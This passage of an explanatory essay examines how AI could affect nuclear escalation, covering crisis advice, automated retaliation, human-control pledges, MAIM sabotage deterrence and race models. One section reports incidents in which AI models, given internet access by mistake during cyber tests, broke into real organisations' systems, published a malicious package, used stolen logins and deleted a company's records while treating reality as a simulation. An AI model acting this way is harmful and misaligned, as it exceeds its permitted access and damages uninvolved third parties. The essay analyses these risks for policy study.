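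Singer is probably right that governments do not intend to let a chatbot launch missiles, and Payne says that no one proposes it. Singer is less convincing when he adds that leaders would not follow an AI's advice against their own judgement, because advice can shape a leader's judgement before it is formed. He also points out that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that some of the most dangerous proposals in the Cuban missile crisis came in the first few days. If a model helps to write the first list of options, it could influence the decision even if no one has delegated the decision to it.

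Simulations are better suited to studying that danger. They can show which options a model tends to propose, whether it gives the same answer twice, and whether adding a deadline or changing the country involved alters its advice. A government could test the exact system its staff use, with the government's own documents and instructions, and reject it if its recommendations swing between diplomacy and nuclear threats.

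Simulations with AI models cannot show what a president would do with the models' advice. A model has no family in the target area and will not have to live with the result. Human players are closer to real leaders, but they don't face the consequences either. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, recalls Robert Kennedy's observation that the pressure of the Cuban crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some of his brother's advisers and overwhelmed others. Anderson thinks it foolish to suggest that a simulation could reproduce that pressure, though it can give officials some sense of it. Real fear might make leaders more careful than the players, or more willing to attack first.

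Research still lacks an experiment that puts people and models together. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more war games on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Researchers could give half of the teams in a crisis game an AI adviser, leave the other half without one, and compare how often each group makes nuclear threats. They could also have the adviser give a deliberately bad recommendation and count how many teams reject it.

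## How AI in military forces could change escalation

AI can affect a nuclear crisis even if no leader asks a chatbot for advice. Armed forces already use it to find targets, guide missiles and sort intelligence. According to AI Frontiers, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, using AI to help track and assign them. Such uses could weaken the conditions for stable deterrence, even though they don't give AI control of nuclear weapons. The first of those conditions is that each side has forces that can survive an attack.

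### Could AI find the submarines?

Missile submarines are safe mainly because nobody can find them, and truck-mounted missiles because they can keep moving. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, describes how AI could change this. By combining data from many sensors, it might detect a submarine's wake or a tiny change in water temperature, or track mobile launchers continuously. The AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner expects advanced AI to locate an enemy's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure, partly because churning seawater limits how much usable sound reaches a sensor. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

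The American political scientist James Fearon argues against these fears in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He means his argument to hold even for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks. To escape mutual destruction, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons in a first strike or intercept nearly all of them after launch, and Fearon thinks AI will not make either reliable.

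A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse. If the rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten is only about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰). A single surviving submarine could ruin many cities. AI could estimate the odds of success, but no one would have real data to check the estimate against.

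The defender can also respond with decoys. Suppose the ten submarines travel among 90 underwater drones that imitate them, and the attacker can't tell which are which. If it can destroy only half of the 100 vessels, its chance of destroying all ten submarines is about 1 in 1,700. AI would help the defender because the drones could use it to adjust their signatures and mimic a submarine's behaviour. Fearon also passes on a colleague's suggestion that countries could keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't reach them.

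Missile defence faces similar problems. An attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. If the defence still worked, the attacker could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the defending country beforehand or release underwater drones near its ports.

Fearon makes a good case that AI will not tempt a calm leader into a surprise attack. In a crisis, however, as Fearon acknowledges, a partial improvement in first-strike capability can increase each side's fear of the other. In the earlier example of two countries with submarines, striking first saved lives only if the other side was more than 95 percent likely to attack. If AI helped the attacker destroy more weapons, cutting its losses from 95 million people to 60 million, that threshold would fall to 60 percent. A first strike would still be a catastrophe for the country that launched it, but frightened leaders would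 have more reason to consider one.

The danger also depends on what leaders believe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Fearon's countermeasures would probably work eventually, but a navy needs years to build a submarine, while a rival might improve its tracking software in weeks. Until the countermeasures were ready, a country might be exposed, or think it was. Some would also create new dangers, since a government has less control over a bomb hidden in a foreign port than over one at its own base.

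### Software is hard to count

Cold War arms control relied on what inspectors could measure. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked the same from outside, but the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). No comparable measurement shows what an AI system can do. Large data centres are visible, but outsiders can't easily tell what their computers are doing.

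Two countries could have equal numbers of missiles and still disagree about who would win, because the result might depend on software, and neither can inspect the other's. Rendall and colleagues point out that both might then enter a war expecting to do well. American leaders discovered that the "missile gap" was imaginary once they had better information about Soviet missiles, but they would find it harder to disprove a "software gap".

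In another chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps concludes that a long period of development that rivals can't see clearly is more dangerous than a fast one they can observe. But rivals can observe development only if governments reveal roughly how capable their systems are, and governments have the least reason to do that for military systems. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed is also a danger, because the superpowers had decades to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction, while AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months.

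### Who broke in, and why?

A government that finds an intruder in its command network may not know who is responsible or whether the intruder means to spy or attack. A false trail could lead it to blame the wrong country. According to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, many experts also fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" AI systems that help with nuclear decisions. The victim might not notice such an intrusion.

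Fearon sees one benefit when neither side can be sure that its own systems are free of intruders, because both are then less confident that they can carry out a complicated attack. But a government that doubts whether its retaliatory forces will work could be pushed toward attacking first, although players in the war game on cyberattacks described earlier did not rush to strike for that reason.

Fearon also expects that disabling a command system would work only for a while, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombs or missiles. This gives the victim a reason to treat a serious intrusion as a sign that an attack is imminent.

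### Less time and more delegation

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers. Hypersonic glide weapons could reduce this to less than ten minutes. They can steer around sensors and so come much closer before anyone detects them, though they fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles.

AI could restore some of the time leaders have to decide by interpreting warnings faster. If officers take ten minutes to interpret a warning and software takes two, leaders gain eight minutes to think. They lose those minutes if the armed forces use the faster analysis to justify a faster launch.

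Outside nuclear forces, commanders have a stronger reason to delegate decisions to AI, because a person may be too slow to stop a drone swarm or a cyberattack. Brundage warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems respond to each other before people understand what is happening. Two systems that each respond within two seconds could make 30 moves in a minute, whereas in 1962 one message from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach American leaders.

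### The dead hand

The Soviet Union automated part of its nuclear retaliation in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand". According to the Modern War Institute, Perimeter would bypass the normal chain of command and pass launch authority downwards if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. In the usual account, leaders first had to activate it during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter.

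A system that ensures retaliation even after a country's leaders are killed can make a crisis safer, because leaders who trust it have less need to launch on a doubtful warning. But the Soviet Union kept its system, Perimeter, secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders while doing little to deter American ones.

A fully automatic version would be far more dangerous. Goldstein and Salib imagine one that launches unless somebody sends it a coded message at regular intervals. If a message is due every day and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, with no other safeguard, the chance of an accidental launch over 50 years would be about 17 percent. They add that a government worried about assassination by drones might instead give more people the authority to launch, which would raise the risk of unauthorised use.

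Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its nuclear command system, a nuclear strike would follow "automatically and immediately", though this may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and the Modern War Institute calls Russia the only country so far willing to deploy fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems. Fearon cites Poseidon as a way around missile defences, so a weapon that preserves deterrence may also weaken human control.

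### What the nuclear powers have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear powers have endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The wording below comes from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026.

| Country | Statement | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | "in all cases – a human 'in the loop'" for the president's decisions |
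| Russia | Report to the same conference, 2026 | human judgment must "play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |
| China | Joint statement with the United States, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times |
| France | Joint paper with the United States and Britain, August 2022 | "human control and involvement" in all critical actions |
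| India | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 | nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution | supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use |

The list has no statement from Israel or North Korea.

These promises are open to interpretation. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs that person's approval to engage a target, while someone "on the loop" can only intervene to stop it. The nuclear powers have not agreed on definitions and are not holding talks on how to enforce the principle. The American scholar Herbert Lin, cited by the Modern War Institute, notes that it is often unclear whether the promises cover the assessment of early warnings. If they do not, a president could make the final decision but base it entirely on a machine's assessment of what is happening.

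The nuclear powers have also resisted international rules. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The United States and Russia opposed the resolution in committee, and every nuclear power opposed it or abstained in the final vote (RSIS, *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). All nine nuclear powers boycotted a conference at which, on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control (Lederer, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*, 2026).

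### How AI could prevent a war

Better software might have caught several of the false alarms described earlier. In 1979, a system that compared all the sensors at once might have shown within seconds that the warning came from an exercise tape. In 1995, similar software could have matched Norway's research rocket to the notice Norway had sent. Software also does not become exhausted, as the crew of the submarine B-59 did.

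AI could also help leaders understand each other. Kreps suggests using it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement before anyone orders one. If both governments use similar simulations, they may expect similar consequences. Rendall and colleagues add that AI could help monitor arms control agreements and might be less prone to the emotions and mental limits that distort human decisions.

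Fearon thinks AI will probably favour the defender on the battlefield, because attacking troops have to cross open ground where sensors can see them. If so, governments would have less reason to start the conventional wars that could turn nuclear. The hope of a quick victory has encouraged many attackers, so discouraging such wars could be one of AI's most valuable effects.

The benefit of better warning systems depends on how people respond to them. Suppose 100 false alarms a year reach officers, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch. The yearly risk is about 1 percent. If AI removes 90 of the alarms, the risk falls to about 0.1 percent. But officers may trust the remaining alarms more because the system is rarely wrong. If each alarm became ten times as likely to lead to a launch, the risk would return to about 1 percent. Militaries can reduce this problem by training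 officers to question the system and by keeping some sensors separate from it. A 2026 scholarly roundtable, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain experience with it.

### AI agents that entered real systems

AI systems can also do things that no government or company intended. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). During cybersecurity tests, its models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a testing partner had given them access by mistake when setting up the tests.

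In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed the situation with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of its records.

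Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with other agents, tried to hide their actions or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. The models were also running without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released versions. But the company was slow to discover what had happened. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs only after OpenAI disclosed a similar case in July. That review missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August.

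Anthropic's account mentions no military targets, so we can only infer how a rival would interpret such an event in a crisis. Suppose Chinese analysts discover that an intruder operating from an American network has broken into a supplier of their early-warning system. They estimate an 80 percent chance of finding such an intrusion if the United States were preparing an attack, and a 10 percent chance if it were not. If they had put the chance of an attack at 1 percent, the discovery raises their estimate to about 7 percent. If they had put it at 20 percent because of a crisis, their estimate rises to 67 percent, which is above the 60 percent threshold for striking first in the example of partly exposed submarines, but well below 95 percent.

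American officials might honestly deny responsibility but be unable to explain the intrusion, because the company had not yet found it. Analysts would be less alarmed if they knew that AI agents often caused such accidents. If they had a 40 percent chance of finding an intrusion even when no attack was coming, they would put the chance of an attack in the crisis at 33 percent. Publishing reports of these accidents could therefore make the next one less dangerous, although a real attacker could then claim that its intrusion was also an accident.

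### A crisis, step by step

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and both the Chinese and American militaries use AI widely. Only some steps in the crisis would still leave room for the kind of human check that Stanislav Petrov provided in 1983.

1. *Both governments raise their alert levels.* People make these decisions and can reverse them.
2. *An American contractor's AI agent, during a test, breaks into a company that processes data from China's warning satellites.* Nobody ordered this and nobody in Washington knows about it. There is no human check, because the contractor will not read the logs for weeks.
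3. *Chinese software links the intrusion to American submarine movements and puts the chance of an attack at 67 percent.* An analyst can challenge this figure if the system shows the evidence behind it. An analyst who sees only the figure has little to question.
4. *China's automated defences jam American satellites to hide its mobile missiles.* Commanders approved the rule months earlier, but nobody approves this particular use of it. China's promise covers the use of nuclear weapons, so it does not prevent the jamming. To American officers, the loss of satellites looks like the start of an attack.
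5. *A Chinese satellite reports five American missiles.* A Chinese officer can doubt this for Petrov's reasons, too few missiles and no radar sighting, if the radar reports arrive separately. But suppose one AI system combines all the data and treats the earlier intrusion as a reason to distrust the radar. The officer then sees a single warning, marked 90 percent certain, and has six minutes to respond. The officer is still free to reject it, but no longer has Petrov's reasons for doing so.
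6. *The warning reaches China's leader, who alone can order a launch.* This check survives if China keeps its promise. A leader who trusts the submarines and mobile missiles to survive can wait to see whether anything lands. One who thinks AI has exposed them may feel that waiting means losing them. If China instead had a fully automatic dead hand, and it mistook a breakdown in communications for the leader's death, it could launch without reaching this step.

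## Can rivals deter a race to superintelligence?

In the Taiwan example, both governments fear a nuclear strike. A race to superintelligence would add the fear that one country will gain a permanent lead. It could do this without attacking anyone, by finishing an AI project first. A Cold War superpower that fell behind in missiles could still destroy its enemy, so it could tolerate being behind for a while. But if superintelligence gave one country reliable missile defences or control of its rivals' computer networks, those rivals might lose their deterrent.

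This fear depends largely on the possibility that AI will take over AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully autonomous AI research an *intelligence recursion*. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year, and a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old speed.

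### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks (director of the US-based Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a country that built superintelligence could dominate every other country if it kept control of it, and could destroy them all if it lost control. Other governments would be in danger either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A government that expected this would have little reason to start.

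The trigger is a "destabilizing" project, and an intelligence recursion is the clearest example. Ordinary services such as chatbots should not be targets. The response would go up a ladder:

1. Spying on the developers.
2. Covert sabotage that makes training go badly.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary.
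5. Threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI.

They think this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders or hackers could still sabotage it.

Several measures are meant to keep the sabotage limited. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war. They would improve their cyberattacks so that they need not use missiles, and build data centres far from cities. Inspections would help them tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. AI systems might eventually do this and report only whether a site was breaking the rules, without revealing its secrets. Governments would agree not to fortify their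 data centres, much as the 1972 treaty restricted missile defences. The stand-off would be temporary, giving them time to develop better ways of checking on each other.

### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM's name deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but a country using MAIM threatens to stop a project before anyone has used the result, rather than to punish an attack after it happens. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They therefore think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the conditions for MAD, such as a secure ability to retaliate.

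Mutual assured destruction (MAD) lets a government with a secure deterrent wait until an attack is unmistakable. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on prevention, so a government has to act on a forecast of what a rival's unfinished project will do. MAIM also works only as long as AI projects are vulnerable to attack, whereas MAD is safest when weapons can survive one. A country that hides its data centres therefore gives its rivals a reason to strike early.

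### Can a rival see what is happening?

Governments can sabotage the right projects only if they know what those projects are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that they will:

- Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing power than they expected.
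- Progress may come in bursts that are too fast for intelligence agencies to follow.
- Many laboratories are working at once, some of them at several sites.
- Spying to measure a rival's progress looks much like spying to steal it, so it may itself increase tension.

A false alarm could lead a government to attack a harmless project, such as a national cloud-computing service. Suppose that one of a rival's twenty large AI projects is an attempt at a recursion, and that analysts classify each project correctly 90 percent of the time. On average, they would flag 0.9 dangerous projects and 1.9 harmless ones. If their government sabotaged every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless.

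Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that the threat of sabotage gives governments a reason to accept inspections. David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that this reasoning is circular. A government would need to monitor its rival's projects before it could make a credible threat, but it is relying on that threat to get the rival to accept monitoring. The only way out he sees is to threaten something else the rival values, which would be a much more aggressive policy.

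Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research is hard, even with access to a company's internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic in 2026 by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

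Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial version of Arnold's espionage problem, because the facts that would reassure a rival about a project might also help the rival catch up.

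Even the people who saw the evidence were unsure what it meant. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

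Two governments that had agreed to treat a twofold speed-up as grounds for sabotage could have read this evidence and honestly disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached that threshold. Spies might steal the redacted pages, since Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, but the governments would still have the same ambiguous data that divided the experts. The METR study does suggest that inspection can work when a company cooperates, because a small team learned a good deal in less than three months.

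### Where is the red line?

AI research becomes automated gradually, whereas a nuclear attack is a distinct event. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, call this a "salami slicing problem", since no single slice of progress seems worth a war. Abecassis adds that a company can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because any model that is much better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers also keep finding ways to improve a model after its main training, so a project that looked safe at an inspection might not stay safe.

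Hendrycks and Khoja answer that thousands of AI systems designing their successors without human help would be a clear enough red line. Abecassis worries that this process could finish before anyone responded, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid, even though that threshold is imprecise. If a government misjudges the limit, early sabotage can serve as a warning.

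The power grid is an imperfect comparison because a government that wants to avoid American retaliation can leave the grid alone. Under MAIM, it is unclear which research programmes are acceptable, so a government may have no obviously safe choice except to stop improving its AI. Covert sabotage is also a poor warning because developers may mistake it for an ordinary software fault, repair it and carry on.

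### Would sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers watch a model's training closely and can return to an earlier version if something goes wrong. Even the Stuxnet computer worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian nuclear centrifuges it could reach. In tabletop exercises on superintelligence, the American and Chinese sides have often sabotaged each other's projects, slowing both but stopping neither.

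Delaying both projects does not necessarily help the country in second place. Suppose the leader needs 12 months to reach superintelligence and its rival needs 18. If sabotage halves the speed of both, they will need 24 and 36 months. Everyone gains time for safety research, but the leader will finish 12 months ahead instead of six.

The larger problem is that a government loses only the project if sabotage succeeds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that it would lose about as much by giving up the project voluntarily. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 1,000 if it succeeded. If sabotage stops it 90 percent of the time, the government still gains 90 on average. Sabotage alone would deter the government only if it worked more than 99 percent of the time. If each successful act of sabotage came with a punishment that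 added a loss of 200, the government would instead lose 90 on average. Abecassis therefore thinks that MAIM would have to rely on threats near the top of the ladder, where the danger of war is greatest.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A government that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, and may avoid the riskiest methods if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. If it fortifies its project and refuses all inspections, it reveals its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can verify an agreement. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to gain time, but a weaker one for calling MAIM deterrence, because a government that thinks it is racing for its survival may accept all of these consequences.

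### Could sabotage lead to nuclear war?

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each could threaten to retaliate for an attack on its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat to show that vague red lines can work. If the threat protects the American power grid, it may protect American data centres too, since Chinese leaders might decide that nuclear war would be worse than American superintelligence. It would then deter the sabotage on which MAIM depends.

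Hendrycks and Khoja believe that trying to dominate the world through superintelligence is itself an act of aggression, and that sabotaging the attempt is self-defence. They expect more governments to agree as they come to understand the danger. They also argue that a government with no hope of slowing a rival by sabotage might choose outright war, so removing the options short of war would not make the world safe. This is plausible, but people in the attacked country would still have to accept the other side's view of what counts as self-defence.

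Attacking an AI project would be preventive, and the United States rejected preventive attack even when it alone had atomic weapons. Rendall and colleagues, citing a RAND working paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's apparently harmless research. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction or doubt that an attack would work. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might take that risk again if they saw clear signs of an intelligence explosion.

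Suppose Chinese leaders count American domination as a loss of 500 and nuclear war as a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that an attack on an American project has a 60 percent chance of stopping it and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. They should expect to lose less by attacking if they think the project is more than about 31 percent likely to lead to domination. If the attack had only a 20 percent chance of stopping the project, that threshold would rise to about 71 percent. Doubts about superintelligence and doubts about sabotage therefore both discourage an attack. Better evidence that AI had begun to improve itself recursively would reduce the first, and better cyberweapons would reduce the second.

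### The "suicide region"

MAIM assumes that countries will try to stop each other. Tan instead asks when two countries would deploy advanced AI if neither could stop the other, and concludes that fear of a shared catastrophe may not restrain them at all.

Let V be the value of the AI to the winner. In this model, π is the chance that the AI behaves as intended, and D is the loss each country suffers if it does not. Deploying the AI costs I, and the loser of the race receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are

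First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

A catastrophe would strike both countries, so the term (1 − π)D is in both lines and cancels when a government compares them. Deploying first is the better choice whenever V is larger than

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose that D is 1,000, I is 10, and the AI has an even chance of behaving as intended. The prize is worth 300, and the loser gets none of it. The first country to deploy then has an average payoff of 150 − 500 − 10 = −360, while a country that waits as its rival deploys averages −500. Each therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed and each got zero.

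In this example, a prize of just over 20 is enough to start the race, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds 1,020. Tan calls the range between these figures the *suicide region*. Doubling the damage from a catastrophe raises the upper figure to 2,020 and leaves the lower one at 20. In the earlier nuclear example, by contrast, greater damage from retaliation made a first strike less attractive, because a country that waited could expect to survive.

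A government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it gives its own AI a 55 percent chance of behaving as intended and its rival's a 50 percent chance. Going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 50, five times the cost of deployment. It would deploy even if there were no prize, despite believing that it had a 45 percent chance of causing the catastrophe. Both governments could believe at the same time that their own AI was the safer one.

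### Which assumptions drive the result?

The catastrophe cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting only if the rival is certain to deploy. Let r be the chance that the rival deploys if a government waits. When the loser gets nothing, the prize needed to justify going first becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D)/π. The numbers above give the following results.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | Prize needed to justify going first |
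|---|---|
| 100% | 20 |
| 90% | 120 |
| 50% | 520 |
| 0% | 1,020 |

Even a 10 percent chance that the rival will hold back makes the prize needed six times as large. This helps to explain why a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND gave a more hopeful result, in which two countries could both hold back if the harm from losing control outweighed the advantage of going first. Tan explains that the governments in their model could still choose whether to race, while those in Tan's model are already racing.

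Governments could therefore make waiting safer by verifying that their rivals are far from success. But Tan warns that verification can have the opposite effect near the end of a race. A government that learns its rival is about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own or, if MAIM is right, attack. Tan suggests promising the loser a share of the benefits to make losing less frightening.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, and it could probably steal an American model. A country that protected its nuclear forces well could also keep its deterrent without leading in AI. Supporters of MAIM reply that a gap of a few months could become enormous during a recursion. At the twofold speed-up METR estimates, six months of research is worth a year at the old pace, far less than the five years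 it would be worth at a tenfold speed-up. But METR's estimate covers well-defined tasks at one company, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

In Tan's model, giving the loser a modest share of the prize does little to discourage a race. If the loser gets a quarter of the value, the prize needed to start a race rises only from 20 to 40 in the example. The prize must reach 100 if the loser gets 40 percent, and 1,000 if the loser gets 49 percent. Racing therefore loses its appeal only when the rivals expect the loser to do almost as well as the winner. Stealing the winner's AI model might make that possible, but only if the thief could copy it quickly and had enough chips to run it.

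**Does the winner control its system?** Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is "highly likely and the default" if anyone starts a recursion at full speed with today's safeguards. If so, winning the race is worth little. In Tan's model, that alone does not stop a government that thinks its rival will deploy regardless. But if both governments believed they would probably lose control, each would have a good reason to hold back and could expect the other to see that too. The situation may be most dangerous when each government thinks only the other is reckless.

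### Three ways to lose

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would expose the United States to three dangers. It might lose to China, since at most one country can win. It might provoke a war, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or the winner might lose control of the AI, and then every country would lose.

They consider the third danger potentially the worst, and expect a race to increase it. Developers under pressure would have less time for safety research and more reason to loosen restrictions, while secrecy would make it harder for countries to share what they learned. Even if the leading governments were careful, others might not be. A 2020 survey found 72 projects aimed at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and several of the people behind them dismissed safety concerns.

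Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion in 2024, arguing that the United States should race because a large lead would let it slow down near the end and make its AI safe. Rendall and colleagues object that China might launch a preventive war before the United States finished, and that an American government might not use its lead to improve safety. Aschenbrenner's plan could work if the leader was far ahead, knew it, and could pause without being overtaken. But a leader with a six-month advantage and poor information about its rival would find it hard to pause for a year.

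The United States and China may not have begun a race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see less secrecy and control over technology than during the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China, a strange choice for a government that thought it was racing for its survival. Rendall and colleagues also find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is almost entirely the creation of people connected with the United States. If American officials believe that story, they may speed up their own programme and give China a reason to compete.

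This is good evidence against the claim that a race is inevitable, though China's public behaviour cannot rule out a secret project. It is less reassuring about the speed of progress, because the acceleration METR measured took place at a private company, and companies can race each other even if their governments do not.

### What carries over from nuclear history?

MAIM is one of many attempts to apply nuclear history to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 such works. Critics often object that AI has thousands of civilian uses, private companies develop much of it, and software is harder to detect than a bomb factory. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison can still be useful. It gives researchers a vocabulary, helps them learn from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. A difference can also be informative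 if it shows why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The table sorts some of the main precedents in this way.

| Nuclear precedent | What probably carries over | What probably does not |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | Rivals may hold back if both are vulnerable | A clear attack, followed by certain retaliation |
| Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Secrecy is unlikely to protect a long lead | The need to build a weapons industry after stealing the design, since a thief can run a copied model on existing chips |
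| Controls on uranium and plutonium | Governments can restrict a scarce physical input, in this case advanced chips | A stable minimum requirement, since better software can reduce the number of chips needed |
| The Baruch Plan of 1946 for international control | Rivals will reject a plan that seems to preserve one country's lead | Government ownership of the most advanced projects |
| American help with Soviet nuclear safety | Each rival benefits if the other has fewer accidents | Simple devices that a country can share without revealing much else |

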